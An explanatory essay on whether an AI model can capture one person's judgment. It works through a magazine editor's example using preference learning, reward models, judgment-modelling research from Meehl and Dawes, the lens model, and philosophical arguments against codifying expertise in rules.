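# Can a person's judgment be captured in an AI model?

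## What it would mean to capture a person's judgment

Developers can now train an AI system on one person's decisions, ratings, written rules or collected writings to judge new cases as that person would. Psychologists were already fitting statistical formulas to individual experts' decisions in the 1950s. Those formulas needed numerical inputs, but a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can process an essay or an interview transcript directly.

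There is a market for capturing judgment, mostly the pooled judgment of many experts. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (August 2026) describes how companies pay poets, designers and architects to compare AI outputs side by side, in the hope that models will acquire something like taste. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge does such work for AI laboratories, expects models with taste "very soon", but Ben Huffman, whose company Contra also sells expert feedback, doesn't believe anyone can give a model taste. They disagree partly about facts and probably partly about what "taste" means, since a system could pick the poems a poet would pick and still lack whatever Huffman has in mind.

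Suppose the editor of a magazine of essays and reporting has accepted 200 submissions over the years and rejected 1,800, and the magazine has kept every text along with her decision. Her publisher wants a model that decides as she does.

### Judgment, standard, criterion, preference

Judgment is deciding how good, fitting or right a particular case is when no agreed procedure settles it. The editor uses judgment to decide whether an essay is worth running at 7,000 words. Some of her work doesn't require it. For example, if the magazine never runs anything over 8,000 words, a word counter can reject the longer pieces.

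A standard is what she judges a piece against, whether or not she can state it. A criterion is a stated or measurable feature that she uses to apply the standard, such as "the argument is clear" or "the writer went there". Sadler, in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes nearly the same distinction for teachers who grade students' work, defining a criterion as a property of the work and a standard as a particular level of quality. Sadler also distinguishes a work's qualities, which are its individual properties, from its quality, which characterises the whole, often somewhat independently of those properties. Most editors have probably seen a submission that was clear, well sourced and timely but still not good.

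Preference is the hardest of these words to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", which leaves open what kind of evaluation it is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings: being disposed to choose one option over another, liking one more, and judging one better all things considered.

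Enjoying a piece, choosing it and judging it to be better are different things. The editor has a comic essay about a failed ferry company and a dry, careful report on water rights. She enjoys the ferry essay more but judges the report to be better. Most months she would run the report. When the rest of the issue is grim she runs the ferry essay, so she has both liked and chosen the piece she judges worse. One could answer that she judged the ferry essay better *for that issue*, but then the archive contains a judgment about an issue recorded as a judgment about an essay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about the data that AI companies collect, which mostly consists of judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response follows the instructions, and is a poor guide to what the same people would want in other contexts. The warning that choice and preference differ goes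 back at least to the economist Amartya Sen in 1973, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human feedback.

### Three ways to put her on record

The publisher could start by asking her for rules. She writes a rubric, a list of criteria, and gives each one a weight: 30 points for clarity of argument, 30 for first-hand reporting, 20 for freshness of subject and 20 for prose. Anyone can read it, dispute it and change it, and someone who has never met her can apply it. But it usually leaves out how clear an argument needs to be, the exceptions she would make without thinking, and the rest of her tacit knowledge, which she uses but cannot fully put into words.

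The publisher could instead use the archive without questioning her. Her labelled choices reflect considerations she never put into words, as long as they affected what she accepted. But each label is only a yes or no. The file on a rejected essay doesn't include her reason, how close the decision was, or what else she was considering that day. The underlying difficulty is that behaviour is not the same as the mental state behind it, which the textbook chapter *Whose?* calls the inversion problem. If B is behaviour, M is mental state and C is context, the problem is that P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M), meaning that the probability of a behaviour depends on the context as well as the mental state.

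The running example in *Whose?* is an AI assistant that learns from a peer reviewer's past reviews. One reviewer averages 800 words and another 400. Developers who take length as a sign of thoroughness will misread both if the difference reflects available time, because the first is a professor with a light teaching load and the second is a postdoc writing at midnight. Circumstances also affect an editor's decisions. When she rejects one piece because its argument is weak and another because the issue is already full, the two entries in the archive are identical.

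The remaining source is her own words, including editorials, letters to writers, memos to staff, and perhaps a few long interviews. "Digital twin" is a common name for an AI system that is given this sort of material and set up to answer as she would. The material contains her reasons in her own vocabulary and a good deal about what she thinks a magazine is for. It doesn't show how she weighs those concerns when two of them conflict over a particular essay. She also had aims other than explaining her judgment. She wrote most of her rejection letters to be kind, and in an interview she may describe the editor she would like to be.

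The publisher can combine all of this. Labelled choices need the most explaining because somebody has to turn past decisions into a procedure for judging a new essay.

### From choices to scores

Preference learning is the family of methods for capturing a person's judgment in a model. It usually works from comparisons. One reason, Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Comparisons also suit questions with no answer key, such as which of two poems is better.

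Suppose the publisher shows the editor submissions two at a time and asks which is better for the magazine. Her picks are preference data. The usual way to get from picks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each piece has a score r, and the probability that she picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

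The expression on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1. Since e is about 2.718, the probability that the editor picks A is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The scores can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the ones that make the editor's actual picks as probable as possible.

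This assumption about her could be false. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C, and she should pick A over C about 88% of the time. But she could favour A over B for its reporting, B over C for its prose, and C over A because its subject is in the news, and no set of single scores can produce that cycle. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". Lambert also notes that real preferences violate the conditions that would justify a single score because they drift, depend on framing, can run in circles, and have many dimensions.

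A more immediate problem for the publisher is that a score of 3 doesn't mean "publishable". Only the differences between scores count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Comparisons produce a ranking without a cutoff, and the cutoff is what Sadler means by a standard. Lambert makes the same point about the data, noting that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers may be wrong.

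The editor's accept-or-reject decisions do contain information about the line. One can treat the line as an extra competitor with its own score t, so that the probability of her accepting a piece with score r is the logistic function of r − t. This works if t is constant across the whole archive, which is doubtful because she made the 2,000 decisions over years, in months when she had plenty of material and months when she had little.

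A reward model replaces the table of scores for particular pieces with a function that can score any new text. It is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. For each training pair, the network scores the piece she chose and the piece she passed over. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to her choice. If the chosen piece scores 1 point higher than the other, the error is about 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the error is about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average error, and afterwards the publisher can use it to score new essays.

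The publisher could stop there and use the scores to sort the mail. AI companies mostly use reward models to train another model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the pipeline, whose name is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps:

1. People rank different outputs of a language model.
2. Where several people have ranked the same output, the designers aggregate the rankings. (With a single editor this step drops out.)
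3. The designers fit a reward model to the results.
4. They use its scores to fine-tune the language model, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

In the last step, the language model produces a draft, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards drafts that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The publisher could use this to train a model to write essays that the editor's reward model scores highly. The score has to be much more reliable for this than for sorting submissions, because training will favour any feature that raises it, including features the editor has never considered.

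### Four things "capture" can mean

Say the publisher now has a model, built from whatever mix of sources, and announces that it has captured the editor's judgment.

In the least demanding sense, a model captures her judgment if it makes the same decisions she does. To test this, the publisher can hold back 200 of her decisions from training and count how often the model agrees with them. But she rejects nine pieces in ten, so a model that rejected everything would agree with her about 90% of the time. A fairer test would look separately at the pieces she accepted, or give her and the model a new batch of close calls.

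A model matches an editor's reasons when its decisions depend on the same features of a submission as hers do. We can test for this by changing only one feature of a submission and asking both to decide again. Suppose nearly all the pieces she accepted had first-hand reporting, and nearly all had clean copy too, because experienced reporters tend to be tidy. A model that responds only to clean copy could do very well on the held-back decisions. But if we add typos to a well-reported piece, the model will reject it even though the editor still accepts it.

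A reward model makes this kind of failure hard to notice because it outputs a single score that combines judgments of the reporting and the prose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in stages instead. The person evaluates each option under separate concepts, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides.

Even if the model passes this test too, and responds to reporting, clarity and sourcing as the editor does under every edit anyone tries, it may still lack a grasp of significance. Grasping significance means understanding why a standard matters well enough to see when its usual criteria defeat its purpose. One of the editor's criteria is that every serious claim has a named source, and its purpose is to let readers rely on what they read. To test whether the model grasps this, the publisher needs submissions that satisfy either the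 criterion or the purpose, but not both. In one, farm workers describe abuse by an employer who would hurt them if the magazine printed their names, and the writer has privately shown the editor pay slips and recordings. In another, every claim has a named source, but all the sources turn out to work for the same lobbying firm. The editor accepts the workers' story and rejects the lobbyists'. A model whose reasons matched hers on ordinary submissions, where named sources and reliability go together, could easily do the opposite.

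If the model's reasons really matched hers, the match may extend to these pieces too, and grasping the significance of a standard may be nothing more than a thorough enough match in reasons. But any actual test tries only a finite number of edits, which somebody has to think of, so a model can pass every test of reasons that its makers ran and still fail on a case nobody imagined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a modeller who doesn't know why people prefer what they do is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways those people would endorse.

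However accurate a model is, its verdict counts as the editor's own decision only if it has the authority to stand in for her. Suppose a rejected writer asks who turned him down. Whether the magazine can honestly answer "the editor" depends on whether she agreed to let the model decide, whether she can overrule it, and whether she will answer for the result. Imagine a deputy who has worked beside her for twenty years, agrees with her about every piece, for her reasons, and understands the magazine as well as she does. Until someone gives him the job, his opinion of a submission is only an excellent prediction of her decision. A model with the same abilities would be in the same position.

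Coyne draws this distinction for the people who rate the outputs of language models. Their ratings can *extend* the designers' judgment, so the designers may overrule them whenever they disagree. They can serve as *evidence* about some fact. Or they can carry *authority*, which gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the raters are right. Until the editor authorises her model, its output is at most evidence of what she would decide.

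Authority can also exist without the rest. If the editor approves the word counter, its rejections count as hers, even though it understands nothing. And a rival editor might understand exactly why her standards matter and still disagree with her on half the close calls.

Coyne also warns of designers who advertise one of these roles while using another, so that responsibility seems to pass to the raters when the designers have kept control. The publisher could do this without making any false claim about accuracy. Even if he has trained the model only on the editor's comparisons, somebody still has to choose the cutoff for acceptance. If he sets it high to save on writers' fees and the rejection letters still carry her name, she appears responsible for a decision he made, even though the ranking may be hers.

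## Statistical models built from a judge's past decisions

The strongest early evidence that a formula can capture judgment comes from psychologists who used only a weighted sum. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed using linear models to work out how a corn judge was thinking. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), credits him with anticipating the psychologists by 32 years.

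Such a model of the magazine editor would need an assistant's ratings of each submission, from 1 to 10, on reporting, argument, prose and freshness, along with the editor's overall mark for each submission. Psychologists call the rated inputs cues. Linear regression finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to her marks. The resulting formula, a model of the judge, can mark new submissions without her. Goldberg (1970) reports in *Man versus Model of Man* that, after ten years of research, psychologists could build such formulas for many sorts of clinical judge. The formulas agreed with a clinician's responses about as well as he agreed with himself.

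A better-known line of research fitted formulas to what had actually happened instead of to a judge's decisions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with professionals' predictions, and concluded that the formulas did better. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) counted closer to 140 comparisons, with a few exceptions to Meehl's conclusion, particularly in medicine. In one study of 743 parole decisions, none of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with how the parolees behaved over the next year. A formula using offence type, past convictions and violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

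Surprisingly, a formula fitted only to a judge's past decisions, with no information about outcomes, tends to predict those outcomes better than the judge does. Meehl's formulas, by contrast, are fitted to outcomes, so they don't capture anyone's judgment.

### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, to explain how a model of a judge could predict better than the judge. For example, an admissions officer predicting applicants' grades sees cues such as test scores and references. Both the officer's predictions and the eventual grades depend on these cues to some degree. The lens model fits one weighted sum of the cues to the grades and another to the officer's predictions, then compares the two. It uses five correlations, where 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

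- **Achievement, r_a**, is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the actual grades.
- **Predictability, R_e**, is the correlation between the grades and the weighted sum that fits them best. It is low when the cues contain little information about grades.
- **Consistency, R_s**, is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the weighted sum that fits *those* best.
- **Matching, G**, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the officer weights the cues much as the grades do.
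- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero when the officer notices something true that the formulas miss, such as a cue nobody listed or a combination of cues that matters more than its parts.

The unexplained part of each quantity doesn't correlate with the cues, because regression has already extracted everything a weighted sum can. Predictions and grades can therefore be related in only two ways, through the weighted sums or through the leftovers, and the lens model equation adds the two:

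r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these numbers from 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, matching was 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C 0.05. The first term of the equation is therefore 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80, or about 0.51, and the second is 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60, or about 0.02. Their sum, 0.53, is slightly below the reported average achievement of 0.55 because multiplying averages doesn't generally give the average of the products.

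If the formula fitted to the officer's predictions replaces the officer, R_s becomes 1, because a formula agrees perfectly with itself, and the second term disappears. This leaves G·R_e, which averages 0.64 across the tasks. The formula omits whatever the officer knew beyond the weighted sum, but applying the sum consistently adds more accuracy than that omission removes.

The name "consistency" can mislead, because R_s falls short of 1 partly because people are erratic and partly because a weighted sum can't reproduce everything they do. An officer who always applied the same complicated rule would still have an R_s below 1 if no weighted sum could reproduce that rule.

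### The policy without the noise

Goldberg's own test used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile from least to most psychotic, using only the scores. Clinicians at the time believed that the meaning of each score depended on the others. If the psychologists read the profiles this way, a simple weighted sum of the scores should have reproduced their ratings poorly.

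According to Dawes, the models beat 26 of the 29 clinicians from whom Goldberg had derived them. The margins were small. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses and the typical model's 0.31, while the best clinician scored 0.39 and the best model 0.43. In the lens equation, the typical clinician's matching was 0.68, predictability 0.46 and consistency 0.77. Perfect consistency would therefore raise the correlation by 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and discarding what the clinician saw beyond the weighted sum would lower it by about 0.05. The clinicians had some valid insight that the formula lacked, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy slightly more than that insight increased it.

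Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician has a policy, a more or less valid way of weighting the evidence, but applies it unreliably because of boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. Regression recovers the policy and leaves out the noise. He found some support for this by averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings of each profile. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, so a model of the averaged ratings should have little noise to remove. That model did slightly worse than the averaged ratings themselves (0.33 against 0.35).

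Other researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. At the University of Illinois, psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and a model of each judge did better than that judge. Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some badly skewed financial ratios and found that 72% of the models now beat their officers. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, got 80% of the firms right.)

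If the explanation is correct, the publisher could own a model that always judges the way the editor does on a good day.

### Random weights do about as well

According to this explanation, the model removes noise, and what remains is the judge's own expertise. The model's advantage over the judge supports only the first claim. Testing the second requires comparing the judge's weights with weights from another source, in a formula that is just as free of noise.

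Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan made that comparison in 1974. For each of five tasks, they put the cues on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per task, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the actual outcomes, as Dawes reports them.

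| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
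| Artificial values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks and came within 0.01 of them in Goldberg's. The judges' weights had a clear advantage over random ones only in the ellipse task, where the experimenters had invented the outcome and told participants the right answer after every trial. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five tasks. Some of these figures are less reliable than others (the 0.19 for the admissions committee is based on 23 students), but the pattern doesn't depend on any one row.

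The reason is that, near the best set of weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions. Psychologists call this a flat maximum. Suppose two editors judge submissions only on reporting and prose. One counts reporting twice as heavily as prose, and the other does the reverse. Despite their opposite priorities, their scores will be similar across a large pile of submissions. If the two qualities vary by the same amount and are unrelated, the editors' scores will correlate at 0.80. If good reporters tend to write well, so that the qualities correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the editors' scores rises to about 0.93.

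The two editors' scores diverge on unusual pieces. Suppose a submission is two standard deviations above average in reporting and one below in prose. The first editor gives it 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, well above the middle of the pile, and the second gives it 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, exactly in the middle. Such cases show how the editors' standards differ, but they have little effect on a correlation calculated over hundreds of ordinary submissions.

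Because of the flat maximum, the average matching score (G) of 0.81 may show only that judges know whether each cue predicts a higher or lower outcome, not that they give the cues nearly the right weights. Dawes and colleagues point out that any two weighted sums with the same signs will correlate highly. Two people who each picked positive weights at random for two unrelated cues would have a matching score of about 0.81 on average. Karelaia and Hogarth found a slightly higher average, 0.88, in tasks with two cues.

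So if a model predicts outcomes better than the judge, that shows it is steady and its weights have the right signs. It doesn't show that the weights are the same size as the judge's, and in the Oregon tasks the judges' sizes did worse than arbitrary ones. Predicting the judge's own decisions doesn't show it either, because the same flatness means that a model with different weights can predict them almost as well. If the first editor's formula correlates at 0.80 with her marks, the second editor's formula will correlate with them at 0.80 × 0.93, or about 0.74, which would probably satisfy a publisher who had only the second formula.

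The weights in a fitted model may still be right. With enough decisions, and enough submissions that are strong in one respect and weak in another, the publisher can use regression to tell the two editors apart. He could check the fitted weights by testing whether they predict the editor's decisions on new submissions better than equal weights do. If they don't, he has learned what she looks for but not how much each thing matters to her. Even if they predict clearly better, that wouldn't show that she adds anything up in her head. Paul Hoffman, who helped introduce these models, called them "paramorphic" in 1960 because they simulate a judgment without describing the thinking that produced it.

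### Someone has to choose the cues

Since the weights matter so little, Dawes thinks most of the skill in these formulas lies in choosing what to look at and turning what one sees into ratings. In his view, people are good at both but bad at combining the results. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Dawes compares knowing what to look at with chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider.

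Hillel Einhorn's study of pathologists separates the ability to assess individual features from the ability to combine them into an overall judgment. The pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal at the time. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But when Einhorn fitted a formula to survival times using the nine feature ratings, it predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists had picked up useful information from the slides that was lost when they combined it into an overall rating.

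That formula takes its weights from the outcomes, like the formulas Meehl studied. A model of the pathologists, with weights taken from their overall ratings, would have repeated their mistake. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists that model's advantage over the pathologists as −0.01. Capturing the experts' policy brought no improvement here. The valuable part of their judgment was in the nine ratings, which no formula had produced.

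The editor's formula also depends on somebody to decide that "reporting" is a cue and to score each submission on it. If the assistant who does the scoring can't tell a month of reporting in a town from an afternoon on the telephone, no choice of weights can recover the difference.

Some facts are too rare to become cues in a model. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the formula. A formula fitted to past evenings couldn't have included a weight for broken legs, because too few of those evenings involved one. The editor might similarly receive a submission that has top marks on every cue but quotes a source the writer invented. If that happened twice in 2,000 decisions, a model that missed both cases would lose almost nothing in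 measured accuracy.

Letting a person overrule the formula when something like this turns up can make predictions worse, because people tend to see exceptions too often. In the few settings that researchers had studied by 1993, Dawes and colleagues report, experts who could see a formula's answer and change it did worse than the formula alone. Researchers in one experiment told participants that, among the leading non-pitchers for baseball's Most Valuable Player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they set the rule aside more often, and both groups did worse than the rule.

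Dawes also tried this on his own department. Oregon was about to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cutoff, then secretly included anyone below it who seemed to have a special strength. None of his colleagues noticed, and none rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cutoff with a comparable strength and better grades and test scores.

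These results give good reason to distrust exceptions when predicting grades or awards, but they matter less for capturing a person's judgment. The editor's exceptions are part of her judgment even if a stricter reader would call them mistakes, so a model that removes them is less like her.

### When a model of the judge helps

Later reviews confirm that models of judges usually predict outcomes better than the judges do, but the advantage is modest and varies between tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann analyzed 35 studies covering 52 tasks. They excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn as they went, because feedback on decisions is rare in real life. The models' correlations with outcomes were on average 0.07 higher than the judges', and the models did better in 42 of the 52 tasks.

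Whether experts benefit as much as novices is unclear. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis, the gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. When they corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error, the gain was larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). Karelaia and Hogarth found that the formula's advantage was 0.11 over novices and 0.01 over experts. Their experts also had a higher C than their novices (0.17 against 0.03), which suggests that experienced people make more use of things the formula leaves out.

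Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the formula had a smaller advantage over the judges when they had to work out the cues for themselves than when the experimenters supplied them (0.05 against 0.10). The editor is experienced and works from the text of a submission, not from four ratings supplied to her. If her job resembles any of these tasks, it resembles the ones where a formula improves least on the judge.

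*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on forecasters who had no outcomes to learn from. The researchers asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature for each month in three cities: one in the US, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Participants saw no past temperatures and received no feedback. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and compared the curve with the real temperatures.

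The curves were more accurate than the estimates, by 0.75°F on average for people working without any aid, whose average error was about 16°F. The gain was largest for Southern Hemisphere cities, where the seasons are reversed and people made the biggest errors. There was no clear gain for American cities. However, a much cruder method, averaging a person's estimates for the months before and after, worked about as well. This seems similar to the earlier result with random weights. Temperatures change gradually from month to month, so almost any smoothing will bring a jagged set of guesses closer to the truth, whoever made them. The improvement comes from this pattern in the weather, and we can learn little from it about how any participant thinks.

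### Judging with no outcome to predict

All these studies score judgments against something a researcher can look up, such as a diagnosis, a grade, a survival time or a temperature. Goldberg meant his method for situations where nobody has that information. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to the people who called. He tested the method where outcomes were available and reasoned that the result should hold where they weren't. That is a fair inference if an outcome exists but the judge hasn't learned it, as with the callers.

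It is much less clear that the editor is predicting anything. The publisher could score her decisions against readership, subscriptions or prizes, but the editor may run the report on water rights knowing that few people will finish it, so low readership wouldn't show that she had misjudged it. Without an outcome, R_s, which measures how well a weighted sum fits her marks, is the only one of the lens model's five numbers that can be calculated.

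It also becomes harder to tell policy from noise. When a formula predicts diagnoses better because it ignores a clinician's deviations, it is reasonable to conclude that the deviations were mostly errors. But suppose the editor gives 85 to an essay that her formula scores at 60. She may have been in a good mood, or she may have seen something in the essay that four ratings don't capture, and no later event will show which. Marking it again in a month would help only if her answers are reasonably stable.

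Dawes describes one decision made by formula with no outcome to check it against. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and civil liberties and minority groups objected to the type the police had chosen. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight to give each factor, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

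Equal weights suited Denver because the parties needed a compromise between several people's priorities, whereas the publisher is trying to record one editor's. If she cares twice as much about reporting as about prose, a formula that weights them equally might pick as many prizewinners as she does, but it would misrepresent her priorities.

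## Writing a person's standards down as rules

The editor's rubric awards points for argument, reporting, freshness and prose, so the publisher doesn't have to infer her priorities from her past decisions. Suppose an assistant rates every submission from 0 to 10 on each criterion, a spreadsheet converts the ratings into a total out of 100, and the magazine accepts anything that scores at least 70.

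A magazine receives two manuscripts in the same week, a report on a county's new bus contracts and a retired nurse's memoir of the last month of her brother's life. The memoir has no argument, the nurse interviewed nobody for it, and the magazine has already run plenty of essays about grief.

| | Argument (30) | Reporting (30) | Freshness (20) | Prose (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus report | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 81 |
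| Nurse's memoir | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 41 |

The editor takes the nurse's memoir after two pages and turns down the bus report, which she finds lifeless. Changing the weights wouldn't help much. For the memoir to outscore the report, prose would have to count for about two-thirds of the points, with the other criteria keeping their relative weights. Even then, an equally polished but hollow memoir with the same four ratings would get the same total as the nurse's.

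University teachers have the same trouble, according to Sadler. They judge some work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, and other work mediocre although it does well on all of them. They can't always name the quality missing from the list. They often adjust the ratings until the total matches the grade they already think the work deserves. If the editor did that, her rubric would only record decisions she had made some other way.

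She could instead amend the rubric so that memoirs earn their first 60 points for candour, not for argument and reporting. Then she receives a very candid divorce memoir that would humiliate the writer's teenage children. She rejects it and adds an exception to protect children. The next piece is half memoir and half reporting, and she has to decide which rule covers it.

### The argument against codifying judgment

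Some philosophers believe that repairs like these never end. Their claims combine into an argument:

1. Experts go by more than they can state.
2. A rule doesn't settle how to apply it.
3. For any finite list of rules, a case will eventually come up in which following them is plainly wrong.
4. So no set of rules captures an expert's standard.

The idea that experts can't state everything they rely on comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that people can pick out a friend's face from thousands of others but can't say how they do it.

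*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) reports a test of whether markers know which criteria their marks depend on. In a science department at a British university, three lecturers, after interviews with five colleagues, decided how much each criterion ought to count towards the mark for an exam essay. Markers then gave 3,436 essays an overall mark, as usual, and also rated each essay on the criteria. The researchers used random forests, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to find which criteria best predicted the overall marks. The order of the top criteria differed from the one the lecturers had expected. But many more people did the marking, 14 for the second-year essays and 29 for the third-year ones, so some of the difference may reflect disagreement between colleagues rather than a gap between what any one marker says and does.

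Experts also leave out things they could have stated. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a set of tests of expert-level writing for language models, includes a student assignment for which the instructor had a private rubric. The private rubric included everything in the rubric the students saw, plus further criteria.

When an expert can't state a rule, someone else may be able to. Most English speakers say "a big red bus", never "a red big bus", without knowing why, and linguists have written down the rule for ordering adjectives. So Polanyi's point shows that the editor can't fully explain her own judgment in rules, but it doesn't show that there are no further rules to find.

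Even if she could state all her standards as rules, someone could still misapply them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to continue a series of numbers by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain that "add 2" means taking the same step after 1000 as before it, but the pupil could misunderstand "the same step" too, along with any further rule for applying the first one.

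Hardly anyone who has learned to count does what this pupil does. Wittgenstein thought that people with similar training and a shared practice mostly apply a rule alike without having to interpret it. A written rubric therefore relies on its users having roughly the same practice as its author. This matters much more for a criterion like "the argument is clear" than for a word limit. Sadler reports that teachers often agree on the grade for a piece of work but differ substantially on how well it meets each criterion.

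The conclusion depends on the claim that every list of rules eventually fails. John McDowell made this claim about moral virtue in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argues that however carefully someone drew up a code of what virtue requires, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would strike them as wrong, even though they hadn't changed their mind. McDowell doesn't prove this, but he finds it implausible that any adult's moral outlook would fit into a code, and he uses Wittgenstein's example of the pupil to attack the assumption that anyone who judges consistently must be following a formula.

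One can look for such cases with Sadler's test for a list of criteria, which is to find or invent a work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The list is sufficient only if nobody can produce either. The memoir and the bus report show that the editor's rubric fails on both counts. Such works would presumably be harder to find for longer lists. Sadler once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, which usually have between 6 and 12 each. But the failure of many lists can't show that every possible list would fail. A publisher might also accept rules that go wrong once in a thousand submissions.

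### What happened when programmers tried

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, applied this kind of argument to computers. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he described the AI programs of the time as applying explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that people cope with new situations through bodily skills and a background sense of what matters, and that nobody had managed to write that background down. Adding rules about which facts are relevant only creates more rules to apply, as with Wittgenstein's pupil. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules and experts mostly don't. They cited Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots to scan the cockpit instruments in a fixed order. Researchers tracked the instructors' eyes and found that the instructors didn't follow that order themselves.

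Meanwhile, programmers were building expert systems to do what Dreyfus thought impossible. An engineer would interview a specialist, turn the answers into if-then rules, run the rules on real cases, show the specialist the mistakes and revise. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used around 500 rules to recommend treatment for bacterial infections. In a test published in 1979, eight outside specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Written rules can evidently match experts when the field is narrow enough.

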